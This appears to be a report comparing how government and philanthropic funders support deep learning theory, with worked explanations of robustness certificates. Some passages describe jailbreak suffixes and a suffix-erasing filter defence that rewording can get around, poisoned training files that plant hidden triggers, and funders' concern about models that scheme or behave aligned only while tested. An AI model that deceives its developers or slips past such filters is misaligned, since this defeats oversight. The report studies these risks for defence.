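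Most MURI projects have nothing to do with neural networks. The 2026 winners include teams working on quantum optics and on materials for hypersonic flight. But in 2020 the Office of Naval Research chose a team led by Richard Baraniuk of Rice University to work on the foundations of deep learning. Other projects are only loosely related. One, a $7.5 million Army project at the University of Maryland described in Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, is closer to neuroscience than to a theory of existing networks. It studies astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that might inspire new AI designs.

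### A certificate from random noise

Theorists can escape the race between attacks and defenses by proving that no change below a certain size will alter a network's answer on a given input. Such a proof is called a certificate. The standard example is randomized smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. (Cohen later studied the edge of stability.) The paper came out in February 2019, the same month DARPA briefed potential applicants for GARD, so GARD could not have funded it.

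The method turns any classifier $f$ into a steadier one, $g$. It makes many copies of the input $x$, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ labels a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies "stop sign" and gives no other label to more than a share $p_B$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the noisy copies move with it, and some may leave the region that $f$ labels "stop sign".

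Nobody knows the shape of that region, so the proof assumes the worst one. As the cloud moves forward, the points furthest behind it lose the largest fraction of their probability. The region that loses the most therefore consists of everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and nothing in front of it. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

Only the distance to this boundary matters, which reduces the problem to one dimension. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The boundary must start at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the image for the region to contain a share $p_A$ of the copies. After the move it is closer by $r$, so the share for "stop sign" is still at least

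$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

By the same argument in the other direction, a rival label's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. "Stop sign" keeps its lead as long as the first number is larger than the second, which is true for every $r$ below

$$R=\frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$. At exactly that distance, both shares could be 50% in the worst case. The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more lopsided:

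| Share for the top label | Share for the rival | Radius with $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.55 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to recognize, so the vote becomes less lopsided. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images against any change of length below 0.5.

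The method's great advantage is that it treats the network as a black box. The noise makes $g$ smooth however irregular $f$ is, so nobody has to calculate a smoothness constant layer by layer. But an operator can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the operator can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$.

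The certified changes are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each value by about 0.012, or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A sticker that covers 50 of the photograph's 1,024 pixels and alters their color values by half the full range makes a change of length 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. The certificate would not cover a conspicuously altered stop sign like the one DARPA used to justify GARD.

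### Why text resists the method

An operator can't add a little noise to words directly, but could add it to the list of numbers that a language model converts each token into. However, an attacker who swaps one word for another may change those numbers by far more than any radius the operator can certify. The model's output is also a problem, because a majority vote works for a few fixed labels but not for essays that are all different.

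Researchers have mostly responded by changing the kind of noise and asking a yes-or-no question about the model's output. Some randomly replace words with synonyms. SmoothLLM (2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the model's safety training held. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that the attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed.

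*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, also from 2023, drops the random noise. It defends against attackers who add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The operator erases tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the operator erases up to 20 tokens and the nonsense is no longer than that, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the filter will catch the attack whenever it would have caught the request alone.

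This guarantee covers any suffix of that length, including ones nobody has invented yet. It requires far more checks when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. To undo up to three insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens, the operator would have to check 166,751 versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Rewording the request can get around this guarantee too.

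### The AI Forge program

On June 1, 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a program they developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 had called for a program of this kind. AI Forge is meant to bring universities, government agencies and the companies that build the most capable AI models into one forum that funds and manages university research.

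The program's agenda came from a January 2026 workshop with eight of these companies and AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

For interpretability, DARPA wants researchers to identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It also wants ways to trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps, and to check scientific results from systems whose knowledge exceeds that of experts. The control thrust aims to keep AI systems doing what their operators intend, both now and as the systems become more capable. The robustness challenges include attackers who use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second, and groups of AI agents, some of which an enemy has taken over.

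In another robustness challenge, closer to the mathematics of certificates, DARPA warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files can plant a hidden vulnerability in a model trained on internet-scale data. It asks for ways to "verifiably bound the influence" of such files. One method already does this for classifiers. An engineer assigns each training file to one of 50 groups by a rule that ignores the other files, trains a separate network on each group, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each manipulated file can change at most one vote. If 35 networks predict one label and 15 another, nine manipulated files can narrow the result to 26 against 24 but cannot reverse it. However, each network trains on only about 2% of the data, and few organizations could afford to train 50 separate language models.

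DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. As GovSignals presents it, the second list adds a fourth heading, AI assurance, and moves the problem of checking scientific results that exceed human expertise there. It also replaces the five adversarial robustness challenges with two broader ones.

### Money and first projects

In its request for information from universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. Nearly 130 universities responded, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

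Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum. Each university can submit one proposal per round. A governing council picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners, who receive 12-month subcontracts. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million per project in the first round. The limit includes overhead but not computing, so teams request cloud access and model credits separately. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Teams should release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so alignment researchers outside the forum could use them.

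The only overall figure for AI Forge is $40 million, from a statement by the Department of War (the current name of the Defense Department) reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The statement does not specify the period or who pays. At $1.5 million per project, that would cover at most 26 projects, and fewer after administration and computing costs.

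The first round had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the forum's site still showed no active projects, and DARPA's program page lists none. The program will probably favor experiments and software over theorems, because teams have only 12 months before they must demonstrate results to the council. An NSF–Simons team could spend five years on a hypothesis.

### Whether AI Forge has a safety motive

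One reason to count AI Forge as a mainstream program is that DARPA justifies it on national security grounds. DARPA says companies neglect problems specific to military use because solving them brings no quick profit. It expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and it wants "American AI dominance" to rest on secure and reliable systems. It also holds that the military benefits of models that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks. A funder mainly concerned with severe risk from advanced AI would want to examine that claim before accepting it.

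DARPA says it wants to lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems." It also asks for tests that can detect deception and estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures." NSF mentioned no such risks in the NSF–Simons call. Some people in the alignment community see AI Forge as an opportunity for their own work. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers write, calls the program's foundational work a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

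The post shows what its writers hope for, not why DARPA is paying. Judged by DARPA's stated reasons, AI Forge is still a mainstream program, because DARPA presents control as something military users need in order to rely on AI. But the distinction is weaker here than for any of the earlier programs. If defense officials come to see losing control of an AI system as a national security threat in its own right, the two motives will be the same, and a rule based on stated reasons will no longer separate them. The first awards will be better evidence, because the challenges are broad enough that the council could choose mostly work on battlefield reliability or mostly work on overseeing systems more capable than their operators.

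## Public theory programs in Europe and Canada

The German and British governments also fund deep learning theory, through science agencies rather than defense agencies. Many of the researchers they fund are applied mathematicians, who study neural networks partly because they want to use them to solve equations and reconstruct images.

### Germany's priority program

In May 2020 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, approved a six-year priority program called Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning (SPP 2298). Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich who also belonged to the THEORINET team, coordinates it. The DFG sets the subject of a priority program, and researchers across Germany propose their own projects.

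The call for the second and last three-year period, DFG's *Priority Programme “Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning” (SPP 2298)*, lists three viewpoints:

- The statistical viewpoint covers what networks can represent, how they train and when they generalize.
- The applications viewpoint covers safety, robustness, interpretability and fairness.
- The viewpoint of mathematical methods covers new ways to solve differential equations and inverse problems with deep learning, and proofs that they work.

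DFG gives scientific reasons for the program. It says that most research on deep networks is experimental, that the mathematical foundations are largely missing, and that some networks fail badly after tiny changes to their inputs. It does not mention severe risks from advanced AI, so the program counts as mainstream. The English call uses the word "safety", but this is weak evidence of concern about such risks, because the German *Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, and the program's website translates it as "security". DFG also warned applicants that it might not fund projects that only apply existing methods.

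SPP 2298's website, *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, lists 23 projects and 34 principal investigators at 24 universities. The budget is less certain. DFG announced only a joint figure of about €85 million for the first three years of 14 new programs, an average of about €6.1 million each. *Prof. Dr. Kutyniok coordinates new DFG priority program on artificial neural networks* (Jung, 2020) gives about €8.5 million for SPP 2298, but this may be a mistake, since it is exactly a tenth of the joint figure.

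On these figures, the program cost between €2 million and €2.8 million a year, somewhat more than one NSF–Simons team could receive. That is €60,000 to €83,000 a year for each of its 34 investigators. German universities normally pay their professors' salaries, so this could fund roughly one doctoral student or postdoc per investigator.

### What the German projects study

The DFG's project database lists 32 research projects under *SPP 2298*, besides the coordination grant. Judging by their titles, 12 are about differential equations, control, inverse problems or physical simulation, and another six are about robustness, adversarial attacks or uncertainty guarantees. No title mentions language models.

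Several projects deal with the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the work needed to solve an equation as the number of variables rises. With ten grid points per variable, a function of 100 variables needs $10^{100}$ points. But if the function is a sum of 50 functions of two variables each, it needs only $50\times10^2=5{,}000$. SPP 2298's *Projects* describes Lars Grüne's plan to identify control problems whose solutions have this kind of structure, so that networks of manageable size can represent them. One way to establish such structure is to show that the parts of a system affect one another only weakly.

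Grüne also looks for solutions that combine simple functions in stages. This is a more concrete version of the Berkeley-led team's third hypothesis, that depth helps because each layer builds on the one before. He starts from the problem and asks whether it has structure that a deep network could exploit.

Marc Pfetsch and Sebastian Pokutta want to measure how good the solutions found by gradient descent are. They are developing methods to find the best possible solution exactly, so that they can compare the two. Exact methods of this kind usually handle only small networks, but the researchers could use those networks to test the conjecture that ordinary training gets close to the best fit.

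A project described in TUM's *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning* overlaps more directly with Berkeley's work. In it, Massimo Fornasier and Holger Rauhut set out to explain why gradient descent tends toward low-complexity networks, and to use the answer to compress trained networks for phones.

Other projects seek guarantees. Stephan Günnemann works on certificates for graph neural networks, whose inputs are networks of connections, such as the bonds in a molecule or the friendships on a social media site. An attacker might add or remove a few connections, and Günnemann wants to prove that no change of a specified kind will alter the neural network's answer. Christoph Schnörr applies PAC-Bayes bounds to image segmentation, in which a neural network labels every pixel. He wants to combine a limit on the number of wrong pixels with a map of where errors are likely, which an average error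 rate does not provide.

Matthias Hein's project is perhaps the closest to alignment researchers' concerns. Its title mentions both adversarial robustness and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can request help, even if nobody can guarantee that its answer is correct.

### A limit on reconstructing images

In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok proved that for some reconstruction tasks, no algorithm on a digital computer can reach every accuracy a user might ask for.

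Solving an inverse problem means recovering something from indirect measurements of it. A CT scanner, for example, measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body, and a computer works out the picture. The measurements are

$$y=Ax+e,$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. Scans cost time and money, so there are often fewer measurements than pixels, and many pictures fit the data. A standard way to choose one is basis pursuit:

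$$\min_x\;\sum_i|x_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|Ax-y\|\le\varepsilon$$

This picks the picture with the smallest total brightness, ignoring signs, among those that match the measurements to within $\varepsilon$. It tends to set most entries to zero, which suits pictures that a few numbers can describe. Engineers can also train a network on pairs of measurements and solutions to go directly from one to the other.

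In this theorem, a number is computable if a program can output a fraction within $2^{-k}$ of it for any $k$ the user chooses. By this definition $\pi$ is computable, although no program can print all its digits. A reconstruction method is computable, in the usual sense, if a single program can approximate its output for every picture to any accuracy the user chooses. The program can obtain the inputs as precisely as it needs, but it must eventually stop with an answer guaranteed to be that accurate. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so the theorem applies however fast or large the computer is.

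### The two-pixel example

A version of the example in the proof needs only two pixels and one measurement. Let $y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Basis pursuit assigns all the brightness to whichever pixel the scanner is more sensitive to, however small the difference:

| Sensitivity to pixel 1 | Sensitivity to pixel 2 | Reconstructed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1 | 0.899 and 0 |
| 1.000001 | 1 | 0.900 and 0 |
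| 1 | 1 | Any split of 0.9 between the two |
| 1 | 1.000001 | 0 and 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 0 and 0.899 |

A program can read only finitely many digits of the sensitivities before it answers. If the two sensitivities are exactly equal, it must answer without having found a difference. Changing a digit it has not read leaves its answer the same, but the correct answer is now close to either $(0.9, 0)$ or $(0, 0.9)$, depending on which sensitivity is larger. Those two pictures are about 1.27 apart, so the program's answer is wrong by at least 0.63 in one of the two cases.

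A cleverer program might examine how the digits arise instead of reading them one at a time. The formal proof deals with this using the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

We can build a scanner from any program. Its sensitivity to the second pixel is always 1. Its sensitivity to the first is $1+2^{-q}$ if the program stops after $q$ steps, and exactly 1 if it never stops. Running the program for $k$ steps is enough to calculate the first sensitivity to within $2^{-k}$, because if the program is still running by then, 1 is close enough. The scanner is therefore a legitimate input. But an accurate reconstruction would reveal whether the program ever stops, since all the brightness goes to the first pixel if it does. If the reconstruction method favors the first pixel in a tie, the same argument works with the pixels swapped.

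Boche and colleagues proved that when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4, no computable method stays within 1/4 of the basis pursuit solution for all inputs up to a certain size. For the lasso, a related method that penalizes total brightness and mismatch together, the figure is 1/8. Both figures come from the examples used in the proof, and better examples would give larger numbers. The proof uses Banach–Mazur computability, the weakest standard definition for a method that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the result also holds under stricter definitions.

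The difficulty arises even for problems that numerical analysts call well-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a similarly small change in the solution. On one set of well-conditioned problems, every computable method has a worst-case error of at least 1/10. The test for conditioning doesn't detect the jump because, when many solutions tie, it compares the new solution only with the nearest of them.

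### What follows for guarantees

The theorem shows that no single training procedure can produce, for every scanner and every required accuracy, a network guaranteed to reach that accuracy. The limit applies equally to all other digital methods. Many existing programs improve a picture step by step and, under suitable conditions, provably approach the right solution. Boche and colleagues show that no general rule can determine when such a program is close enough to stop, so engineers have to use rules of thumb.

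A guarantee is possible again if it covers fewer inputs. If engineers know that the two sensitivities always differ by at least 0.001, a program that computes each to within 0.0001 will always choose the right pixel. But no program can decide in general whether two computable numbers are equal, so the program can't reliably warn users about every input on which it might fail.

The theorem is about a single program that must work for every scanner matrix of a given size. A hospital has a particular scanner and knows a lot about it. The proof does not settle whether a suitable program exists for one fixed scanner, so none of this shows that medical scans are unreliable.

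The error in the two-pixel example is also less serious than it looks. When the sensitivities are 1.001 and 1, the picture $(0, 0.9)$, which is counted as wrong, still fits the measurement to within the tolerance, and its total brightness is only 0.1% above the minimum. One measurement can't show which of two pixels was bright, so a doctor would have hardly any reason to prefer the picture with the minimum brightness. The theorem measures how far a picture is from the solution to an optimization problem, and that solution may not be the true picture.

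It doesn't apply directly to chatbots either. The obstacle arises for inputs that vary continuously, but a chatbot reads a finite list of tokens, and a digital computer can solve finite problems exactly. Still, the example shows that even a very simple task may not allow a guarantee of arbitrary accuracy on every input.

Boche and colleagues suggest that different hardware, such as chips modeled on the brain that combine digital and analog computing, might avoid the limit. The limit can disappear in a mathematical model of a machine that stores real numbers exactly. But earlier work found that it returns if the machine receives only approximate inputs, and every physical scanner measures approximately.

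Two earlier papers had already found similar limits for a wider range of algorithms, including some that use random numbers. One showed that for any number of digits above two, there are inputs on which no learning algorithm can get that many digits right. The Munich work added a proof under the Banach–Mazur definition, which starts from mathematical logic.

The paper's acknowledgements list SPP 2298, other DFG grants, two projects funded by the federal research ministry, a graduate school for reliable AI, the Munich Center for Machine Learning and the state of Bavaria. The paper came out in 2022, after the German program had begun, so there is a stronger case for crediting the program with it than for crediting the NSF–Simons awards with the work on benign overfitting. Boche and Kutyniok now have an SPP 2298 project on spiking neural networks, which exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do.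 The project covers theory, trustworthiness and energy use.

### Britain's grant and research hubs

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the British funder UKRI, funds the Mathematics of Deep Learning project (Maths4DL). The University of Bath's *Transforming our understanding of deep learning* (2021) announced £3.5 million over five years from January 2022, or about £700,000 a year, shared by mathematicians and statisticians at Bath, Cambridge and University College London. Nearly all of the money appears to be for theory or for methods built on theory.

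In its summary of the grant, the University of Bath quotes computer scientist Ali Rahimi's 2017 complaint that machine learning "has become alchemy" and claims that hardly any rigorous theory exists of how to set up, train and use deep networks. That claim was too strong even in 2021, because Bartlett and his co-authors had by then published enough theorems to fill a long survey. The project's stated aims are to make trained networks easier to interpret and to explain their robustness and generalization.

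The team's interests resemble those of the German program and, according to Maths4DL, include differential equations, environmental modeling, image processing and inverse problems. The Centre for Mathematics and Algorithms for Data at Bath lists a Maths4DL conference on inverse problems in July 2025. Training is one of the team's most tangible outputs. Maths4DL's *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* describes a summer school in Cambridge in August 2026 with four day-long courses, including one on neural operators. A neural operator maps one whole function to another, for example today's temperatures across a region to tomorrow's.

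In 2023 EPSRC also invited proposals for up to three hubs on the foundations of AI, which would share up to £20 million. UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered each hub £6 million to £8 million over five years to cover 80% of its costs. EPSRC set no research priorities beyond foundational problems such as the "how" and "why" of modern AI, so applicants had even more freedom than under the NSF–Simons call. It excluded proposals that only applied current methods and did not allow hubs to spend the money on PhD studentships.

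EPSRC's stated aims were to meet the demands of real-world applications and keep Britain a global leader in AI. These are mainstream aims. The British and Canadian governments fund AI safety research through separate programs.

The three foundations hubs are among nine that EPSRC set up with a total of £80 million, according to Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*. The Erlangen hub is based at Oxford. A second, INFORMED-AI, is led from Bristol and uses information theory to study distributed AI systems. It aims to make these systems effective, resilient and trustworthy, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

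The third, ProbAI, studies the role of probability in AI models. Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub* reports £8.5 million from EPSRC, slightly more than the call's maximum, and over £1 million from businesses and other partners. Lancaster runs the hub with five other universities under the statistician Paul Fearnhead. The researchers want models that are more accurate, use less energy and make the limits of their predictions clear. ProbAI helped Maths4DL run the Cambridge summer school.

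If all three British hubs received about as much as ProbAI, they cost EPSRC roughly £5 million a year. Their research extends well beyond explaining neural networks. If a quarter to a half of the money goes to deep learning theory, the hubs spend £1.3 million to £2.6 million a year on it, but this is a guess.

In June 2026 UKRI announced a larger British investment of up to £60 million in two laboratories, led by University College London and Oxford, to rethink how AI works and learns. Their main task is to build new systems, such as open-source models that run on ordinary hardware, and to help start companies. Each lab receives about £8 million at first, and UKRI will decide on the rest after an assessment this autumn. The labs may produce some theory, but UKRI is funding them mostly for economic reasons, including reducing Britain's dependence on large technology companies.

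### Canada's part

Canadian public funding for deep learning theory comes mostly through institutes with a broader focus, such as IVADO and the Perimeter Institute. Canada also takes part in REMODEL, which began in February 2024 under an EU staff exchange scheme and sends researchers who study the mathematics of deep learning to partner universities for one to twelve months. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology coordinates it, and the partners include Bath, Cambridge and Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. Like the Simons Institute, REMODEL mainly pays for visits.

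### Small projects and scientific computing

Each NSF–Simons team followed a single plan. In the German program, most projects have one or two lead researchers and their own plan, and the program connects them through conferences, visiting professorships and summer schools. This makes it easier to support an unusual idea, such as a project that combines mathematical logic with image reconstruction. But nobody has to combine the results, and the program's three viewpoints are broad enough to cover almost any good theorem.

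The connection to scientific computing matters more for what researchers in these programs can prove. A mathematician who uses a network to solve a differential equation can put the output back into the equation and measure how closely it satisfies the equation. In favorable cases, that measurement gives a limit on the error. Inverse problems also have a formula for the right answer, although the two-pixel example shows that the formula is not always a good guide. There is no comparable equation for checking whether a chatbot's reply is honest. European theorists have therefore concentrated on tasks where guarantees are easier to state. These tasks also tend to have less to do with the systems that worry alignment researchers.

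Some of the German researchers are moving toward language models. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, SPP 2298's announcement of a summer school in Bavaria from October 5 to 8, 2026, lists courses on optimal control, generalization bounds and generative models. It also lists a special lecture on adversarial tests, from computer vision to large language models, by Leo Schwinn, who has a robustness project in the program.

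## How the questions and budgets compare with safety-motivated funding

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest safety-motivated funder, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, foundations and AI companies. The project's partners include Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation with its own program on trustworthy AI, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the Safeguarded AI program.

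### Shared questions about training

Some of these funders' questions could have come from NSF. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited research on why neural networks generalize so well, citing the random-label experiment. It also suggested studying how real networks differ from the idealized ones in singular learning theory and neural tangent models. In *Learning Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, UK AISI asks what the noise from small random batches does, why some learning rates work better than others, and what determines the steepness of scaling laws. Jeremy Cohen's work on the edge of stability bears on the question about learning rates, and the prediction by Cagnetta and colleagues bears on the one about scaling laws.

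Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares frontier AI development to alchemy, much as the University of Bath did when it announced its mathematics grant.

But safety-motivated funders want the answers for a different purpose. UK AISI hopes to forecast when a model will start "scheming", or deceiving its developers to pursue its own goal, so that developers can intervene before it does harm. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how likely scheming is to arise without anyone intending it, and whether it would begin in the first stage of training, in later stages, or while a finished model works on a long task. Schmidt Sciences wants to understand, predict and control risks from the most capable models. Its first aim, according to *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, is to explain why, despite developers' safety measures, models learn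 goals that fail when conditions change.

| Subject | A mainstream funder's interest | A safety-motivated funder's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | NSF: convergence and optimization in high dimensions | UK AISI: which optimizers and architectures favor helpful behavior, and which favor deception |
| Generalization | DFG: when networks generalize | Open Philanthropy: when they fail to generalize as intended, including by scheming |
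| Testing | DARPA: predicting hidden test scores to within 5% | Open Philanthropy: estimating the chance of misbehavior too rare to appear in random tests |
| Attacks | DARPA's GARD: defenses against altered inputs | UK AISI: the greatest harm that an attacker of a given strength could cause |

### Failures that averages miss

If testers try a model on a million random inputs and find no dangerous behavior, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than about three inputs in a million. The model could still give about 300 dangerous responses over 100 million uses.

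Open Philanthropy sought ways to estimate such small probabilities from a network's internal workings, and UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists the same problem. One approach is to sample inputs that are more likely to cause trouble, then correct the estimate for the skewed sampling. Open Philanthropy was more interested in activation extrapolation, in which researchers fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and calculate how often those numbers would reach a dangerous level.

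For example, suppose a model misbehaves when an internal score exceeds 6, and the score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A few thousand inputs are enough to estimate the curve, which puts the chance of a score above 6 at about one in a billion. But this estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the sampled scores. If one input in a million contains a trigger that pushes the score to 10, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly include no such input, and the estimate will be about a thousand times too low. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted researchers to try their methods first on behavior common enough to count directly.

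A theory team could meet DARPA's target and miss the trigger too, because a failure that rare changes an average test score by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

Concealed failures are harder to deal with than rare ones. UK AISI worries that a model could behave like an aligned one throughout training, then pursue harmful goals once deployed. Predicting hidden test scores, as DARPA asks, can't expose a model that behaves differently outside tests, because all the scores come from tests.

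UK AISI raises a related problem with some proposals from safety researchers themselves. In prover-estimator debate, AI systems argue about an answer so that a weaker judge can assess it. Under certain assumptions, this method can guarantee honesty in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, the guarantee doesn't cover about ten of them. UK AISI asks how to limit what the agent can do in those cases.

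In its call for research on jailbreaks and misalignment, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a goal that its developers tried to rule out, preferably without anyone trying to provoke it. It was less interested in ordinary mistakes, such as hallucinations, because it expected more capable models to make fewer of them. DARPA's GARD program, by contrast, dealt with attacks, in which the attacker has the harmful goal and the network makes a mistake.

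Mainstream funders also pay for much that safety-motivated funders don't ask for, such as methods for solving equations with many variables, clearer medical scans and student training. Open Philanthropy suggested research on why networks perform much better than classical learning theory guarantees, but conceded that this topic is not "directly related to risks from powerful AI". It was willing to fund such work in the hope of learning how networks organize information internally. Much of the Berkeley-led team's research is on the same topic.

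Open Philanthropy also required theorists to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. By that standard, the theorem on benign overfitting in linear regression would probably have needed further experiments to qualify.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF and Open Philanthropy jointly funded one program, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which combined mainstream and safety-motivated funding. NSF planned to award $20 million over two fiscal years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Its reason was that AI systems were growing quickly and entering high-stakes settings such as medicine, criminal justice and finance. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

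The call was much closer to alignment research than the NSF–Simons call was. NSF's list of failures to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives." NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only by improving accuracy, and it left defenses against attackers to other programs. Each team had to state in plain English what it meant by safety, list its assumptions about the environment, and check its guarantees in simulations or working systems. NSF accepted that a guarantee for every possible input might be impossible and asked instead for evidence under realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions.

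NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Most were about robots, self-driving cars, power grids or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Two were about generative AI. In one, Harvard researchers promised theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. In the other, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois set out to verify and enforce safety rules as a model produces its output step by step.

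Although the call had the right wording, it drew mostly engineers who work on machines that move. One likely reason is that the call required a precise definition of safety, and these engineers already had some, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. Nobody has an equally precise definition of honesty for a chatbot. NSF has since archived the program.

### Comparing the budgets

The two NSF–Simons teams are the easiest to compare because their combined funding is $20 million over five years, or at most $4 million a year.

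Safety-motivated funders' totals are much larger, but they cover much more than theory. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. The funder expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports a first funding round of over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

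The table uses exchange rates of $1.34 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro, and an assumed length of three years for the DARPA awards. Most of the theory shares are rough estimates.

| Funder and program | Total | Years | Dollars a year | Share that is deep learning theory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainstream** | | | | | |
| NSF and Simons Foundation, two MoDL teams | Up to $20M | 2020–2025 | Up to $4M | Nearly all | NSF |
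| NSF, SCALE MoDL | $15M | Up to 3, from 2021 | $5M | Nearly all | NSF |
| NSF, MFAI | Up to $8.5M a year | From 2024 | Up to $8.5M | Half to nearly all | NSF |
| NSF, Austin institute | $20M | 2025–2030 | $4M | 25–38% | UT Austin News |
| NSF, MIT institute | $24.9M | 5 | $5M | 10–20% | MIT News |
| Simons Foundation, physics of learning | Up to $8M | 2025–2029 | Up to $2M | Nearly all | Simons Foundation |
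| DARPA, four awards that fit AI Quantified | $10.3M | 3, from 2025 | $3.4M | 47–64% | Award notices |
| DFG, SPP 2298 | €6.1M–8.5M | First 3 | $2.3M–3.3M | Nearly all | DFG; Jung |
| EPSRC, Maths4DL | £3.5M | 2022–2026 | $0.9M | Nearly all | University of Bath |
| EPSRC, three AI hubs | About £25M | 5 | $6.7M | 25–50% | Lancaster University |
| **Mixed** | | | | | |
| NSF and Open Philanthropy, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20M planned | 2023–2024 | $10M | About 9% (1 project of 11) | NSF |
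| **Safety-motivated** | | | | | |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and field-building | $351M | 2025 | $351M | Perhaps 1% | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, the same portfolio | Over $1B expected | 2026 | Over $1B | Perhaps 2–6% | Coefficient Giving |
| UK AISI and partners, Alignment Project | Over £27M | One round | $36M, committed once | 10–25% | UK AISI |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | $10M | 2025 | $10M | Unknown | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

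The mainstream programs still running in 2026 spend between $14 million and $23 million a year on deep learning theory, if the estimated shares are about right. This range excludes the Simons Institute and AI Forge, because it is hard to separate deep learning theory from the rest of their budgets.

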